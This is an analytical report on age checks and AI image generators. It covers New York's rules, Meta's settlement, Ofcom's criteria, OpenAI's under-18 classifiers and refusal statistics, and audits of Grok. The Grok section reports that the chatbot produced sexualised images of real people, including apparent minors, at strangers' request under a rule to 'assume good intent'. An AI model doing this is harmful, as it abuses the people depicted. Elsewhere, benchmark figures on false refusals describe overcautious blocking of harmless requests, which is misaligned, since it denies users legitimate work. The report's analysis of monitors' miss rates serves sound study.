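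These provisions mostly apply to different people. New York's presumption helps a user who has tried every available check without getting a conclusive result. Meta's default applies to a user whose age no method has assessed. New York also restricts users who never take a check, denying them a personalised feed because the platform has not established that they are adults. Meta's clause leaves unclear whether an inconclusive check counts as an assessment. If it does not, a 30-year-old whose photographs are all unusable would get the adult feed on another platform in New York but the teenage restrictions on Instagram.

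As an exception to Meta's default, unassessed users who give their age as 18 or over receive a separately defined set of protections. EFF thinks existing account holders who decline an age check will probably be treated as teen users too, unless Meta can establish their age from information it already has, such as an account more than 18 years old.

New York's presumption would be risky without the total accuracy minimum, because a platform could use a check that seldom gave an answer and then admit nearly everyone. If one method meets the second standard and every 17-year-old takes it, at most 15% of them can pass or get an inconclusive result from it, so the presumption can admit only a small share of minors. The presumption also doesn't help the 20-year-old in the earlier example if the software classifies them as a minor, because that result is conclusive. They need another method or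 an appeal.

### No limit on rejecting adults

The main objection to both documents on accuracy is that they set no limit on false rejections. EFF points out that the settlement gives wrongly classified adults only an appeal. Meta must make the appeal easy to find, decide it in a "timely manner" and explain the decision, but the clause sets no deadline in days.

New York answered the objection in its 2025 proposal, arguing that a limit was unnecessary because platforms already have an incentive to let as many adults as possible prove their age. The argument is partly convincing. Suppose a second check costs a platform $1 per person and succeeds for 85 of every 100 adults whom the first check rejected. The platform gains if each adult who passes is worth more than about $1.18 to it, which is probably true for a large company funded by advertising.

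Rescorla and Cooper reply that platforms must weigh access against the cost and complexity of running several methods and helping users through them. The law's design also weakens the incentive. A rejected adult in New York can still use the platform and see advertisements, so the company loses only the extra income from a personalised feed, but accepting too many minors can put it in breach of the rules. The adults whom software rejects most often are only a few years over 18, so a platform could serve them badly while serving most of its adult users well.

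The case for limiting false rejections is stronger under the Meta settlement than under New York's rules, because a wrongly rejected adult loses more. In New York, they lose a personalised feed and some night-time notifications. On Instagram or Facebook, they could be limited to two hours a day and locked out overnight, and a teen user can relax such restrictions only through a parent's linked account.

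### A limit for the whole system

Rescorla and Cooper of the Knight-Georgetown Institute proposed an alternative to New York's second standard. They would keep the limits on false acceptance for each method, delete the total accuracy minimum and add a "collective maximum failure rate". This rate would limit the share of users who try every available method and still get a false rejection or an inconclusive result. They left the percentage blank because too few platforms used age checks widely to provide evidence for choosing one.

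Their figures show why testing methods separately is not enough. A check based on email addresses failed to confirm 18% of women aged 18 to 24, according to its vendor, Verifymy. Yoti's face estimates rejected 53% of 18-year-olds in the Australian trial, and about 15% of Americans aged 18 and 19 had no valid government photo ID. If these failures were independent, the share of 18-year-old women who failed all three would be

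0.18 × 0.53 × 0.15 = 1.4%.

If instead every woman without an ID also failed the other two checks, it would be 15%. The true figure is probably between these two, since a young woman without a driving licence may also have an email address with few records attached. Measuring the overlap would require testing the same people with all three methods.

As with Australia's sequences of checks, more methods also give minors more chances. If each of three methods accepted 15% of 17-year-olds independently, and passing any one were enough, the system would accept

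1 − 0.85³ = 39%.

Each method would be within New York's limit, but the system as a whole would accept well over twice that share. A limit on collective failure alone could make this worse, because platforms could meet it most easily by adding another method. That limit therefore needs a matching one on the share of minors who pass at least one method. Rescorla and Cooper wanted certifiers to report that share. In its comments on the final rules, the Knight-Georgetown Institute asks for performance standards for the whole system and limits on both false acceptances and false rejections.

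The institute also wants every platform to offer several methods, whereas New York generally requires platforms to offer only an alternative to a government document. It wants certifiers' reports made public too, which would be the easiest of these changes because certifiers must already measure false rejections. The published reports would supply the evidence needed to fill in the blank percentage.

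AFP's *Meta's teen safety deal runs into an unsolved problem* (2026) says the settlement depends on checks that "nobody has figured out how to make work". NIST's results suggest a narrower problem: some facial estimators can meet the limits on good photographs, but only by sending many young adults to another check.

### Objections that better accuracy would not answer

EFF objects to the checks themselves as well as their errors. Meta must assess everyone to find the teenagers, so adults give up some anonymity for no direct benefit. The settlement requires Meta to delete data collected only for age checks, but after an undefined "reasonable period". Meta may keep certain records about the method it used for as long as it needs them to guard against evasion, and must then delete them within 90 days. EFF adds in a separate statement that states could use data collected under the agreement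 for other law enforcement purposes, possibly including abortion investigations.

EFF also sees a risk to teenagers whom Meta classifies correctly. The settlement lets states enforce Meta's restrictions on content for teen users, and Meta has used the underlying rules to remove information about abortion medication. A 19-year-old whom the software takes for 17 could lose access to the same information, so a false rejection can limit what adults see as well as how long they can scroll.

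A limit on false rejections would help that 19-year-old but could reduce privacy, because platforms might meet it by asking people for more evidence. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) proposed a way to check fewer people. Platforms would turn off personalised feeds and night-time notifications for everyone by default, and check age only when a user asked to turn them on. Adults content with a chronological feed would never have to show their face. This works in New York because the law restricts particular features. It would be harder to apply to Meta, which has to find children under 13 whether or not they ask to turn on a feature.

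Rescorla and Cooper suggest reducing what each check reveals by requiring platforms to offer zero-knowledge proofs once a leading phone operating system supports them. These cryptographic proofs let someone show they are over 18 without disclosing their name or exact age. They protect privacy after someone has established their age, but a person with no document may still need a face estimate to establish theirs.

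The trade group NetChoice argues in *New York's Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime* that laws of this kind are "categorically unconstitutional" and that courts have already overturned some of them. If NetChoice is right, New York's rules would be unconstitutional however accurate age-estimation software became.

### Ofcom's criteria without numbers

The United Kingdom has taken another approach. Its Online Safety Act requires certain services to use "highly effective" age assurance to keep children from harmful content, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, decides what qualifies. SCL's *Ofcom publishes final guidance on age checks to protect children online* reports that Ofcom chose not to set numerical thresholds "at this stage".

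Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties* sets four criteria instead: technical accuracy, robustness, reliability and fairness. Ofcom's *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act* defines robustness as how well a method determines age in real use, and reliability partly as how reproducible its results are. Fairness concerns bias between groups. Services that estimate age should use a challenge age, but each service chooses its own. They should also consider offering an alternative if a method works well for only some users.

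These criteria cover problems that New York's percentages miss. Ofcom could question the fairness of a facial estimator that met New York's limits on average but was much less accurate for one group. Ofcom also expects services to take care that adults can still reach legal pornography, although it sets no maximum for false rejections either. However, a service cannot tell in advance how many errors Ofcom will tolerate.

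Companies that sell age checks have asked for numerical targets. Yoti's chief executive, Robin Tombs, praises New York's draft rules in Biometric Update's *New York's proposed age assurance rules 'clearest and smartest' to emerge* and predicts that other regulators will copy them. Vendors benefit from a target they can advertise, but others want clarity too. In June 2026, the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, asked Ofcom to be more specific, according to Biometric Update's *UK tech secretary asks Ofcom to clarify*.

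Ofcom's report the following month gave some support to that request. Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom warns that tougher action is needed on age assurance* (2026) notes that, among children whom services asked to verify their age, the share who faced a highly effective check rose from 25% in July 2025 to 43% in January 2026, so more than half still faced a weaker one. Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) told services that infer age from existing data to switch to a method it lists as highly effective or prove that theirs qualifies. New York allows age inference on the same terms as other methods, provided it passes certification.

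A numerical error limit is clear only if the regulator also says which ages it covers. In 2024, the Age Verification Providers Association proposed that a highly effective system should stop more than 95% of under-18s and more than 99% of under-16s, according to Biometric Update's *Highly effective age assurance poorly defined in Ofcom consult, says AVPA*. A method with error rates exactly at New York's limits would meet that definition if tested on equal numbers of children at every age from birth, because it would accept 1.9% of all minors and 0.7% of under-16s. If tested only on 13-to-17-year-olds, again in equal numbers, it would fail, because it would accept 5.6% of them even if it accepted only 1% of 13-year-olds.

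## Refusals by image and video generators: OpenAI's under-18 classifier

A generator's developer can usually judge a person's age only from the picture, whether the software generated the person or a user uploaded a photograph. Since December 2024, OpenAI has published its rules for both cases, along with some error rates for the earlier versions.

### A real person's age or the impression a picture gives

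Whether a sexual picture is illegal can depend on how old the person in it is or on how old they look. In 1996 the US Congress extended the ban on child pornography to any sexually explicit picture that "is, or appears to be, of a minor", which covered computer-made images and films with young-looking adult actors. In Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition (2002), the Supreme Court struck down this extension as a violation of free speech.

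The opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, starts from two kinds of pornography that the government could already ban: obscenity and pornography made with real children. A work is obscene if the average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals to a prurient interest, if it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and if it lacks serious value (Congressional Research Service, 2008). Pornography made with real children could be banned because making it involves abuse and each new copy harms the child again. The 1996 wording went beyond both categories and could have covered a film of Romeo and Juliet with an all-adult cast if a jury thought one of the actors looked 17. In an earlier case, the Court had suggested casting an adult who looked younger as a lawful alternative to using a child.

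The government replied that defendants could escape conviction by proving that only adults took part. The Court found this defence inadequate because it did not cover possession or computer-made images, and because someone who merely owned a film might be unable to find out who the actors were.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed that the ban was too broad in covering pictures of young-looking adults, but would have kept it for wholly computer-generated pictures of children. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but warned that technology might one day make it impossible to prove that a picture showed a real child, which he thought might justify a narrower law. Photorealistic image generators make that warning more relevant today than in 2002.

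In 2003 Congress passed a narrower law, the PROTECT Act, which the Senate Judiciary Committee (2003) presented as a way to restore the government's ability to prosecute. The current definition, published by GovInfo, covers a computer-made image that is "indistinguishable from" one of a minor engaged in sexually explicit conduct. This test still depends on appearance but is stricter, since a crude animation might appear to show a minor without passing for a picture of a real one. The definition also covers pictures altered to make an "identifiable minor" appear to take part. True age matters here, because the term means a real person who was under 18 when someone altered the picture, or whose childhood picture was used. A separate offence, set out in OpenJurist's *18 USC 1466A*, covers obscene depictions of child sexual abuse, including computer-generated ones.

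British law judges such images by appearance. The *Protection of Children Act 1978* defines a "pseudo-photograph" as an image that appears to be a photograph, however it was made. The law treats a pseudo-photograph as showing a child if the "predominant impression" is that the person shown is a child, even if some of the physical characteristics are those of an adult. For an ordinary photograph, however, a child is a person under 18. An indecent photograph of a 22-year-old who looks 15 can therefore have a different legal status from a generated picture with the same face.

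A company whose tools both generate fictional people and edit photographs of real ones has to deal with both tests. A fictional person has only an apparent age, which the developer can judge directly from the picture. A real 17-year-old who looks 22 is still a minor, and the developer can only infer that from appearance and context. But these laws cover only sexual or indecent pictures. Animating a child's holiday photograph is generally legal, so refusing to do it is the developer's own policy choice.

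### The December 2024 rules for Sora

OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024, for users aged 18 or over. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) describes a classifier that predicted whether a picture showed, or a caption mentioned, someone under 18. The consequences depended on the kind of request:

- If a user uploaded a realistic picture and the classifier judged anyone in it to be under 18, Sora refused to animate it.
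- If a written request appeared to involve a minor, Sora could still make the video, but under much stricter limits on sexual, violent and self-harm content.
- Sora allowed drawn, animated and other fictitious children as long as the content was not sexual.

This division makes sense if the main concern is a real child who never agreed to appear in a video. A written request usually involves no such child, so refusing it outright would protect fewer people. OpenAI also checked two frames of every second of finished video and blocked the whole video if it found a violation. This check matters because a generator may produce someone who looks younger than the user requested.

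The rule on uploads affected few people at first. According to OpenAI's *Sora is here*, only a small group of early testers could upload pictures of people at launch.

### What the published error rates show

OpenAI tested the classifier on 4,974 images. "Child" was the right answer only for realistic children, because the rules allowed fictitious ones.

| Images | Number | Judged "child" | Judged "not child" | Correct |
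|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic children | 1,589 | 1,555 | 34 | 97.9% |
| Realistic adults | 1,370 | 36 | 1,334 | 97.4% |
| Fictitious adults | 965 | 7 | 958 | 99.3% |
| Fictitious children | 1,050 | 323 | 727 | 69.2% |

The percentages here follow from the counts. OpenAI's own table seems to have swapped the figures for realistic and fictitious adults.

Among realistic pictures, the false acceptance rate was 2.1% and the false rejection rate was 2.6%. OpenAI reports a precision of 81%, meaning that 81% of the images judged "child" were realistic children. Of the 366 images wrongly flagged, 323 showed fictitious children, whom the classifier correctly recognised as young but wrongly treated as realistic. Without the fictitious images, precision would have been 97.7%. An illustrator animating a cartoon child was therefore far more likely to be wrongly refused than an adult animating a portrait.

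The test set also contained a higher share of children than real uploads probably would. At these error rates, images of adults would make up about a fifth of the refusals if one upload in ten showed a child, and nearly three-quarters if one in a hundred did.

The greater weakness is that OpenAI gave no results by year of age. The adults tested may include many people in their forties, who are unlikely to be mistaken for minors. Suppose a tenth of the 1,370 adults were aged 18 to 21, and all 36 adults misclassified as minors were in that group. The classifier would then have misclassified 26% of the group while still classifying 97.4% of all adults correctly. The 34 children it missed could likewise be mostly 16- and 17-year-olds.

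OpenAI acknowledged that the classifier might mistakenly flag adults or unrealistic pictures of children. It also cited research suggesting that age prediction models may systematically underestimate the ages of people from certain racial groups. If so, adults from those groups would face more refusals, a disparity like those NIST found at age gates. OpenAI promised to look into such biases over the following months, but its next published results for the classifier did not include error rates by race.

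### Treating doubtful faces as children

In March 2025, OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes a classifier, based on Sora's, that sorted uploads into photorealistic children, photorealistic adults and pictures with no photorealistic person. OpenAI tuned it to classify borderline cases as "child" and said that it might flag younger-looking adults as a result. Facebook had instructed its reviewers to do the opposite and treat borderline cases as adults.

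At launch, ChatGPT would not edit uploaded photorealistic images of children, but it could generate such images from a written request, subject to OpenAI's other rules. A 19-year-old who looked 16 could therefore be unable to change the background of her own photograph, even though ChatGPT could generate an invented 16-year-old in front of the same background.

The classifier correctly labelled 97% of 1,113 photorealistic children but only 77.6% of 919 photorealistic adults, so it mislabelled or overlooked about 206 adults. It recognised 99% of all photorealistic people as such, so it can have overlooked only about 20 of them and must have labelled at least 185 or so adults as children. That is a false rejection rate of about 20%, compared with 2.6% for the Sora classifier.

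Tuning a classifier towards "child" should increase false rejections but reduce the number of missed children. In the 2025 test, the classifier missed 3% of children, slightly more than Sora's 2.1%. The most likely explanation is that the pictures in that test were harder, though the classifier may also have become worse. Without results by age, outsiders cannot tell how much of the increase in false rejections came from OpenAI's caution.

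OpenAI also measured false refusals across all its content rules. It compared a system that blocked requests and finished pictures with a stricter one in which the chat model could refuse too.

| Test requests | Unsafe output, blocking only | Unsafe output, with chat refusals | False refusals, blocking only | False refusals, with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by human testers trying to break the rules | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
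| Generated automatically | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Based on real-world use | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

In the first row, letting the chat model refuse reduced unsafe output by 1.6 percentage points and increased false refusals by 8.5 points. If the test had equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable requests, this trade is worthwhile only if an unsafe picture is more than about five times as bad as a false refusal. Many people would accept that ratio for a sexual picture of a minor, but probably not for every rule in the test. In the last row, both rates changed by only 0.3 points.

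For erotic content, the full system wrongly refused 11.6% of acceptable requests in the human-written test and 14.1% in the automated one. These requests were chosen to be difficult, and the figures do not separate refusals caused by a young-looking face from those caused by the subject matter.

### From refusing to tighter limits

When OpenAI released Sora 2 in September 2025, it began to change what happened after the classifier flagged someone. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), if an uploaded image or video seemed to contain a minor, OpenAI applied tighter safety limits to any video based on it. The same limits applied to recordings made through "cameo", a feature that let users put themselves in videos. OpenAI still restricted other uploads of photorealistic people at launch.

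By March 2026, Sora users could animate photographs of family and friends after stating that the people shown had consented. In *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), OpenAI promised stricter limits for pictures of "kids and young-looking persons". This wording includes adults who look young, so OpenAI could apply the stricter limits to a 23-year-old without deciding that she was a minor. The policy was short-lived because OpenAI withdrew Sora on 26 April 2026.

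A false rejection does less harm under a tighter limit than under a refusal policy. Suppose a refusal policy blocks every request from an adult whom the classifier mistakes for a minor, while a tighter limit blocks one in twenty. The harm of a false rejection, R, then falls to a twentieth. If missing a minor is twenty times as bad as a false rejection under the refusal policy, and the tighter limit prevents nearly as much harm as a refusal, the cut-off falls from 4.8% to about 0.25%. The developer can then apply its stricter rules to almost anyone who looks young.

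The disadvantage of the tighter limits is that Sora now makes videos of real children, and some may be used to humiliate or harass them. If 100 of 1,000 uploads show minors and the error rates from the 2024 test hold, a refusal policy would wrongly block about 24 adults. Switching to tighter limits would spare nearly all of them, but Sora would also animate pictures of some 98 minors that it would previously have refused. If wrongly allowing a minor's picture is twenty times as harmful as wrongly blocking an adult's, the benefit to the adults outweighs the added harm only if the tighter limits prevent about 99% of the harm that refusals would have prevented. If only 10 of the 1,000 uploads show minors, the limits need to prevent about 87% of it.

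That calculation leaves out parents who want to animate a picture of their own child. These parents are probably a better reason for OpenAI's change than the adults whom the software mistakes for minors, because they likely far outnumber those adults. But to serve them, OpenAI has to predict which videos of children are harmless, and a better age estimate would not help with that.

Sora 2's card also gives some evidence on false refusals. For adult nudity and sexual content, OpenAI's final check wrongly blocked 3.8% of acceptable videos without a real person's likeness and 2.4% of those with one. It let through 4.0% and 1.6% of the unacceptable ones, respectively. OpenAI did not report how often these mistakes involved people who looked close to 18.

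### A reasoning model instead of a single label

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes a more general system. Classifiers can refuse a request before it reaches the image generator. A "safety reasoning model", trained to interpret requests and apply OpenAI's rules, then checks the text and any uploaded pictures, and later the finished picture, and can block the process at either point.

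Such a model can use more than a face to judge whether an image sexualises a minor. A school uniform, the other people in the picture and the wording of the request may all be relevant. But a monitor that gave too much weight to the age stated in a request would miss pictures in which the supposed adult looks like a minor, even though the impression an image gives is decisive under the British test.

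At least one generator has often produced such pictures. Castleman and Korolova (2025), in *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models*, asked 192 people to judge the ages of generated girls and young women. In one set of Stable Diffusion pictures, the prompts asked for 18-year-olds, but the subjects looked 15.9 on average. Participants also judged the Black 18-year-olds in Meta's pictures to be 2.2 years older than the white ones, so a single cut-off based on apparent age would restrict fewer pictures of Black 18-year-olds.

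OpenAI tested Images 2.0 with requests designed to produce forbidden pictures of all kinds. In standard mode, 685 of 3,112 generated pictures broke the rules. The check on pictures detected 598 of them and the check on requests detected another 60, leaving 27 undetected. In "thinking" mode, which reasons about a request before generating a picture, 464 of 6,944 pictures broke the rules, and the checks missed 58 of those. The checks missed 3.9% of violations in standard mode and 12.5% in thinking mode. Because violations were rarer in thinking mode, the undetected ones made up a similar share of all pictures in both modes, about 0.9% in standard and 0.8% in thinking.

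Thinking mode produced fewer violations because OpenAI had trained it to turn an unacceptable request into an acceptable picture. For apparent age, this could mean drawing a person who is clearly older. That would often be more useful than a refusal, but the user might not get what they asked for, and a count of refusals would not include these cases.

The September 2026 update, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, compares two new models, Sunburst and Flare, with Images 2.0 on sexual content. All the requests were attempts to get a forbidden picture.

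| Model | Produced a safe picture | Blocked | Showed an unsafe picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 14.5% | 84.5% | 1.04% |
| Images 2.0 | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% |

The percentages fit a test of 193 requests in which the three models showed one, two and four unsafe pictures. The apparent fourfold improvement from Images 2.0 to Sunburst is therefore a drop from four unsafe pictures to one, and OpenAI notes that none of the differences in unsafe pictures shown was statistically significant. A model that failed once in 193 requests could have a true failure rate of almost 3% on requests like these.

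Neither of the 2026 cards gives error rates by apparent age or a rate of false refusals, and neither mentions a separate under-18 classifier. OpenAI says it runs several additional evaluations on "higher-risk categories around minors", but the cards do not include the results. OpenAI disclosed more about false refusals in 2025, when it published figures for both ChatGPT's image generator and Sora 2. A system that blocked every request would produce no unsafe pictures in the 2026 tests, so those results do not show how much the protection restricts adults.

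Refusals can account for much of a good safety score. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark of models that handle both text and images, found that GPT-5 avoided harmful outcomes more often than Gemini 2.5 in every task. Most of GPT-5's harmless outcomes were refusals.

### How other developers' generators behave

Castleman and Korolova also found that companies handled requests for pictures of minors differently in late 2024 and early 2025. Google's Imagen refused so many that the researchers could not collect enough pictures to study. Meta's generator refused some of the requests with sexualised wording, while Stable Diffusion and FLUX refused none of the researchers' requests, whatever the stated age. OpenAI's rules at the time allowed invented children in harmless scenes, which placed them between these extremes.

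Meta's refusals also depended on how the request described age, which suggests that its software was reacting partly to particular words. The generator seemed less likely to refuse sexualised requests for Black girls than for white or Asian girls, but with as few as 15 attempts per request, the differences were not statistically significant.

Refusing nearly every request that mentions a child avoids having to judge borderline faces, but it also blocks pictures for a children's book or a school leaflet. Refusing no such requests leaves the decision to whoever runs the software. The next section describes what happened when xAI's Grok, a widely used service, had inadequate safeguards.

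### Benchmarks of false refusals

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the largest benchmark of false refusals by image generators, does not cover apparent age. It contains 4,600 harmless requests that sound risky, written by a language model and spread over nine categories such as violence, privacy and sexual content, plus 1,785 harmful requests for comparison. The researchers tested Imagen 3, FLUX1.1 Pro, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and two versions of OpenAI's DALL-E 3 on a sample of 200 harmless requests per category (100 for the web version of DALL-E 3).

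| Generator | All harmless requests refused | Harmless "sexual content" requests refused | Harmful "sexual content" requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 68.0% | 100% |
| DALL-E 3, for developers | 18.5% | 34.0% | 98.5% |
| DALL-E 3, on the web | 51.7% | 36.5% | 100% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 62.0% | 99.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2.0% | 7.5% | 16.5% |

Generators that handled harmful requests more safely generally refused more harmless ones too, with a rank correlation of 0.898. But the developer version of DALL-E 3 refused almost as many harmful sexual requests as Imagen 3 and only half as many harmless ones. It also differed greatly from the web version in how often it refused overall, probably because OpenAI used stricter filters on the web. Much of the false refusal rate therefore seems to depend on how a company sets up its safeguards.

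These rates are much higher than ordinary users would experience, because Cheng and colleagues kept only harmless requests that another model, Chameleon, tended to refuse. They used a language model to judge which requests were harmless, although people who checked samples agreed with at least 92% of its labels in every category. All the generators they tested are now old.

The researchers also had a language model reword harmless requests so that generators would accept them. In the sexual content category, only 66% of the reworded requests kept their original meaning. This is a reason for caution about OpenAI's approach of turning requests into safe ones, because a similar change could distort a harmless request without any visible refusal.

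More recent evidence also shows that refusal rates differ widely, but it has even less to do with age. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), which tests for stereotypes in generated pictures, found that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of requests, compared with 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT Image 2. Google's model failed most often on requests about race, at 44%, and some of the race requests it declined were neutral descriptions of nationalities.

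None of these benchmarks measures how often generators refuse requests involving adults who look young. To measure this for uploaded photographs, researchers would need pictures of consenting adults with documented ages, especially from 18 to 25, and a set of ordinary editing requests. They could then report refusals by year of age, as the Australian trial did for age gates. Repeating the requests with photographs of 40-year-olds would show how many refusals were due to apparent age rather than the request itself.

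They would also need to submit each request several times. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) sent each model the same portrait and editing request five times. GPT refused more often than Gemini, and its answers to identical requests were less consistent. An adult who looks close to 18 might therefore be refused once and accepted a minute later, so one attempt per photograph would give a poor estimate of how often that person is refused.

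## Sexualised images made by Grok and the audits that counted minors

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has a public account on the social network X, which xAI also owns. In late 2025, anyone could reply to a post and ask the account to alter the photograph in it, and the altered picture then appeared publicly. In December, more and more users did this to undress people or pose them sexually, and some of those people were minors.

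*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. The surge began when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. The account had already posted an "apology" on 28 December for sexualised images of two girls aged about 12 to 16, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief by the European research group AI Forensics.

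The requests usually came from someone other than the person in the picture. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), the earlier AI Forensics report, examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok and found that 95% were replies. In 97.5% of those replies, the user was not the author of the original post. In most of the examples with minors, teenagers had posted pictures of themselves with harmless requests, and other users then asked for sexualised versions.

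### xAI's rule on ambiguous age

xAI publishes safety rules for Grok online. Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"* quotes them. They gave the highest priority to a ban on requests that "clearly intend to engage" in creating or distributing child sexual abuse material. But xAI also instructed the model to "assume good intent" when users asked for images of young women, and added that the words "teenage" and "girl" do not necessarily mean that someone is underage.

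That is literally true, since 18- and 19-year-olds are teenagers. But suppose that users who ask for a "teenage" person mean each age from 13 to 19 equally often. Then the probability that a user means a minor is five in seven, or 71%. By the formula given earlier, treating the person as an adult at that probability makes sense only if a false refusal is more than two and a half times as bad as a false acceptance, which is hard to defend for a sexual picture.

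The model could still have used other evidence of age, such as the face in a photograph. The more serious problem is that the rule depends on what the user intends. A sexualised picture harms a girl of 16 even if the user sincerely believes she is an adult. OpenAI had made the opposite choice in March 2025, when it tuned its classifier to treat borderline faces as children.

### What the company changed

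X limited image generation by the Grok account to paying users on 8 or 9 January (sources differ). This reduced the number of images, but Grok could still make them. AI Forensics found that verified users' share of the images rose from 22% to nearly 100%.

About a week later, X went further. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, the account would no longer alter pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. Grok would also block users from generating such pictures wherever they are illegal. The Independent dates the new technical limits to 14 January.

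The ban on revealing edits applies to real people of any age, so it doesn't require an age estimate. It seems to have worked on X. AI Forensics found that the share of the account's images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half in late December to below 10% on 13 and 14 January. The earlier limit to paying users may have caused some of that fall.

The changes did not extend to Grok's own app and website. On 19 January, AI Forensics was still finding images there of people it suspected were minors, and reported the images to the French authorities. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* adds that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images, had linked the app to sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13.

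### Why "18 or younger" is not "under 18"

Bouchaud collected 20,000 images that the Grok account had generated between 25 December and 1 January, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a general-purpose Google model, to classify each person's apparent age, apparent gender and clothing. In about 400 images (2%), the model classified the people as "18 years old or younger". AI Forensics' later brief described the same 2% as showing people "appearing under 18", although the original category included 18-year-olds.

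An 18-year-old is an adult, so the later wording is correct only if the model judged nobody to be exactly 18, which is unlikely. The median apparent age of the women was 22.5, and 92% of them looked under 30, so the number of people at each age probably rises steeply from the mid-teens to the early twenties. Eighteen may well be the most common age among the 400 images. If it accounted for a quarter of them, the share under 18 would be 1.5% of the full sample.

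Bouchaud's median ages, 22.5 for women and 31.5 for men, raise a further doubt, because the median of thousands of whole-number ages is almost always a whole number. The model probably gave ranges such as 20 to 25, and the analysis used their midpoints. If so, a face judged to be "16 to 20" would count as 18, and the group would include people whose estimated range extended to 20.

The 2% figure counts all images of people judged to be 18 or younger, not only sexualised ones, as a footnote in AI Forensics' brief makes clear. Bouchaud looked through these 400 images by hand and found 30 of young women or girls in minimal attire, some of them very young, which is 0.15% of the full sample. This search covered only images that Gemini had flagged, so it could not find minors whom the model had misclassified as adults. Bouchaud also checked 100 images by hand to confirm the figures for clothing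 and gender, but a check of that size would include only about two people judged to be 18 or younger, too few to test the age judgments.

### How precise the estimate of 23,000 is

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, studied a slightly later period, from 29 December to about 8 January. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made in those eleven days, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. It counted an image as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual.

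The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH classified 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised and 101 of those as probably showing children. Each sampled image represents about 231 on X, which gives estimates of 3,002,712 sexualised images and 23,338 that appear to show children.

The precision of the second estimate depends on the 101 images. For a random sample of n images in which a share p shows children, the usual 95% interval is

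p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

With p = 0.505% and n = 20,000, the margin is 0.098 percentage points either way. The share lies between 0.41% and 0.60%, and the number of images between about 19,000 and 28,000. The same formula gives 2.97 to 3.03 million for all sexualised images, a far narrower range relative to the estimate.

Later accounts often omit this uncertainty. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, although 23,000 is the middle of the range. CCDH's category is also broader than images a court would find illegal. It covers sexualised images of people who appear to be children, which by CCDH's definition could include a picture of a child in a swimsuit.

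The interval accounts only for sampling error and assumes that CCDH classified every image correctly. A spokesperson told South West Londoner (*Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*) that the estimate came from a "manually reviewed, representative sample", but the published table describes the counts as based on "AI-assisted analysis". Most likely, software sorted the images and people checked the results. If they checked only the images the software flagged as showing children, they could remove adults from the count but could not add minors the software missed.

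People also make mistakes about age. The table shows how some illustrative error rates would change CCDH's estimate.

| Assumption about the 101 images | Minors in the sample | Estimate for X |
|---|---|---|
| All show minors, and CCDH missed none | 101 | 23,300 |
| A fifth show adults | 81 | 18,700 |
| All show minors, but CCDH missed a third of the minors in the sample | 152 | 35,000 |
| A fifth show adults, and CCDH missed a third of the minors | 121 | 28,000 |

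The second and third rows both fall outside the sampling interval, so errors in judging age could matter more than sample size, though these errors may partly cancel out. People probably overestimate older teenagers' ages, so 16- and 17-year-olds being counted as adults is a particular concern.

CCDH's 0.5% is more than three times the 0.15% that Bouchaud found by hand. CCDH counted 101 images and Bouchaud counted 30, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But CCDH sampled the peak of the surge, included boys and used a broader definition, while Bouchaud's collection was not a random sample and came mostly from the days before the peak, so the two figures are compatible. The 2% figure is not comparable with either of them because it includes fully clothed teenagers.

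### How a small error rate doubles the count

Hand review matters so much because few of the images show minors. Suppose 100 of 20,000 images show minors and a classifier finds them all. If it also wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 19,900, it adds about 100 false alarms. The count doubles to 200, and the estimate for X rises from 23,000 to 46,000, even though the classifier is right about 99.5% of the images. The base rate, which affects how many innocent users an age check stops, also affects how accurate this estimate is.

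If researchers know the error rates, they can correct the count:

true share = (q − f) / (s − f),

where q is the share of all images that the classifier flags, f the share of images without minors that it flags wrongly, and s the share of images with minors that it finds. When q is 1% and the classifier finds every minor, an f of 0.2% means that the true share is 0.8%, while an f of 0.9% means that it is only 0.1%. A difference of less than one percentage point in f changes the answer eightfold.

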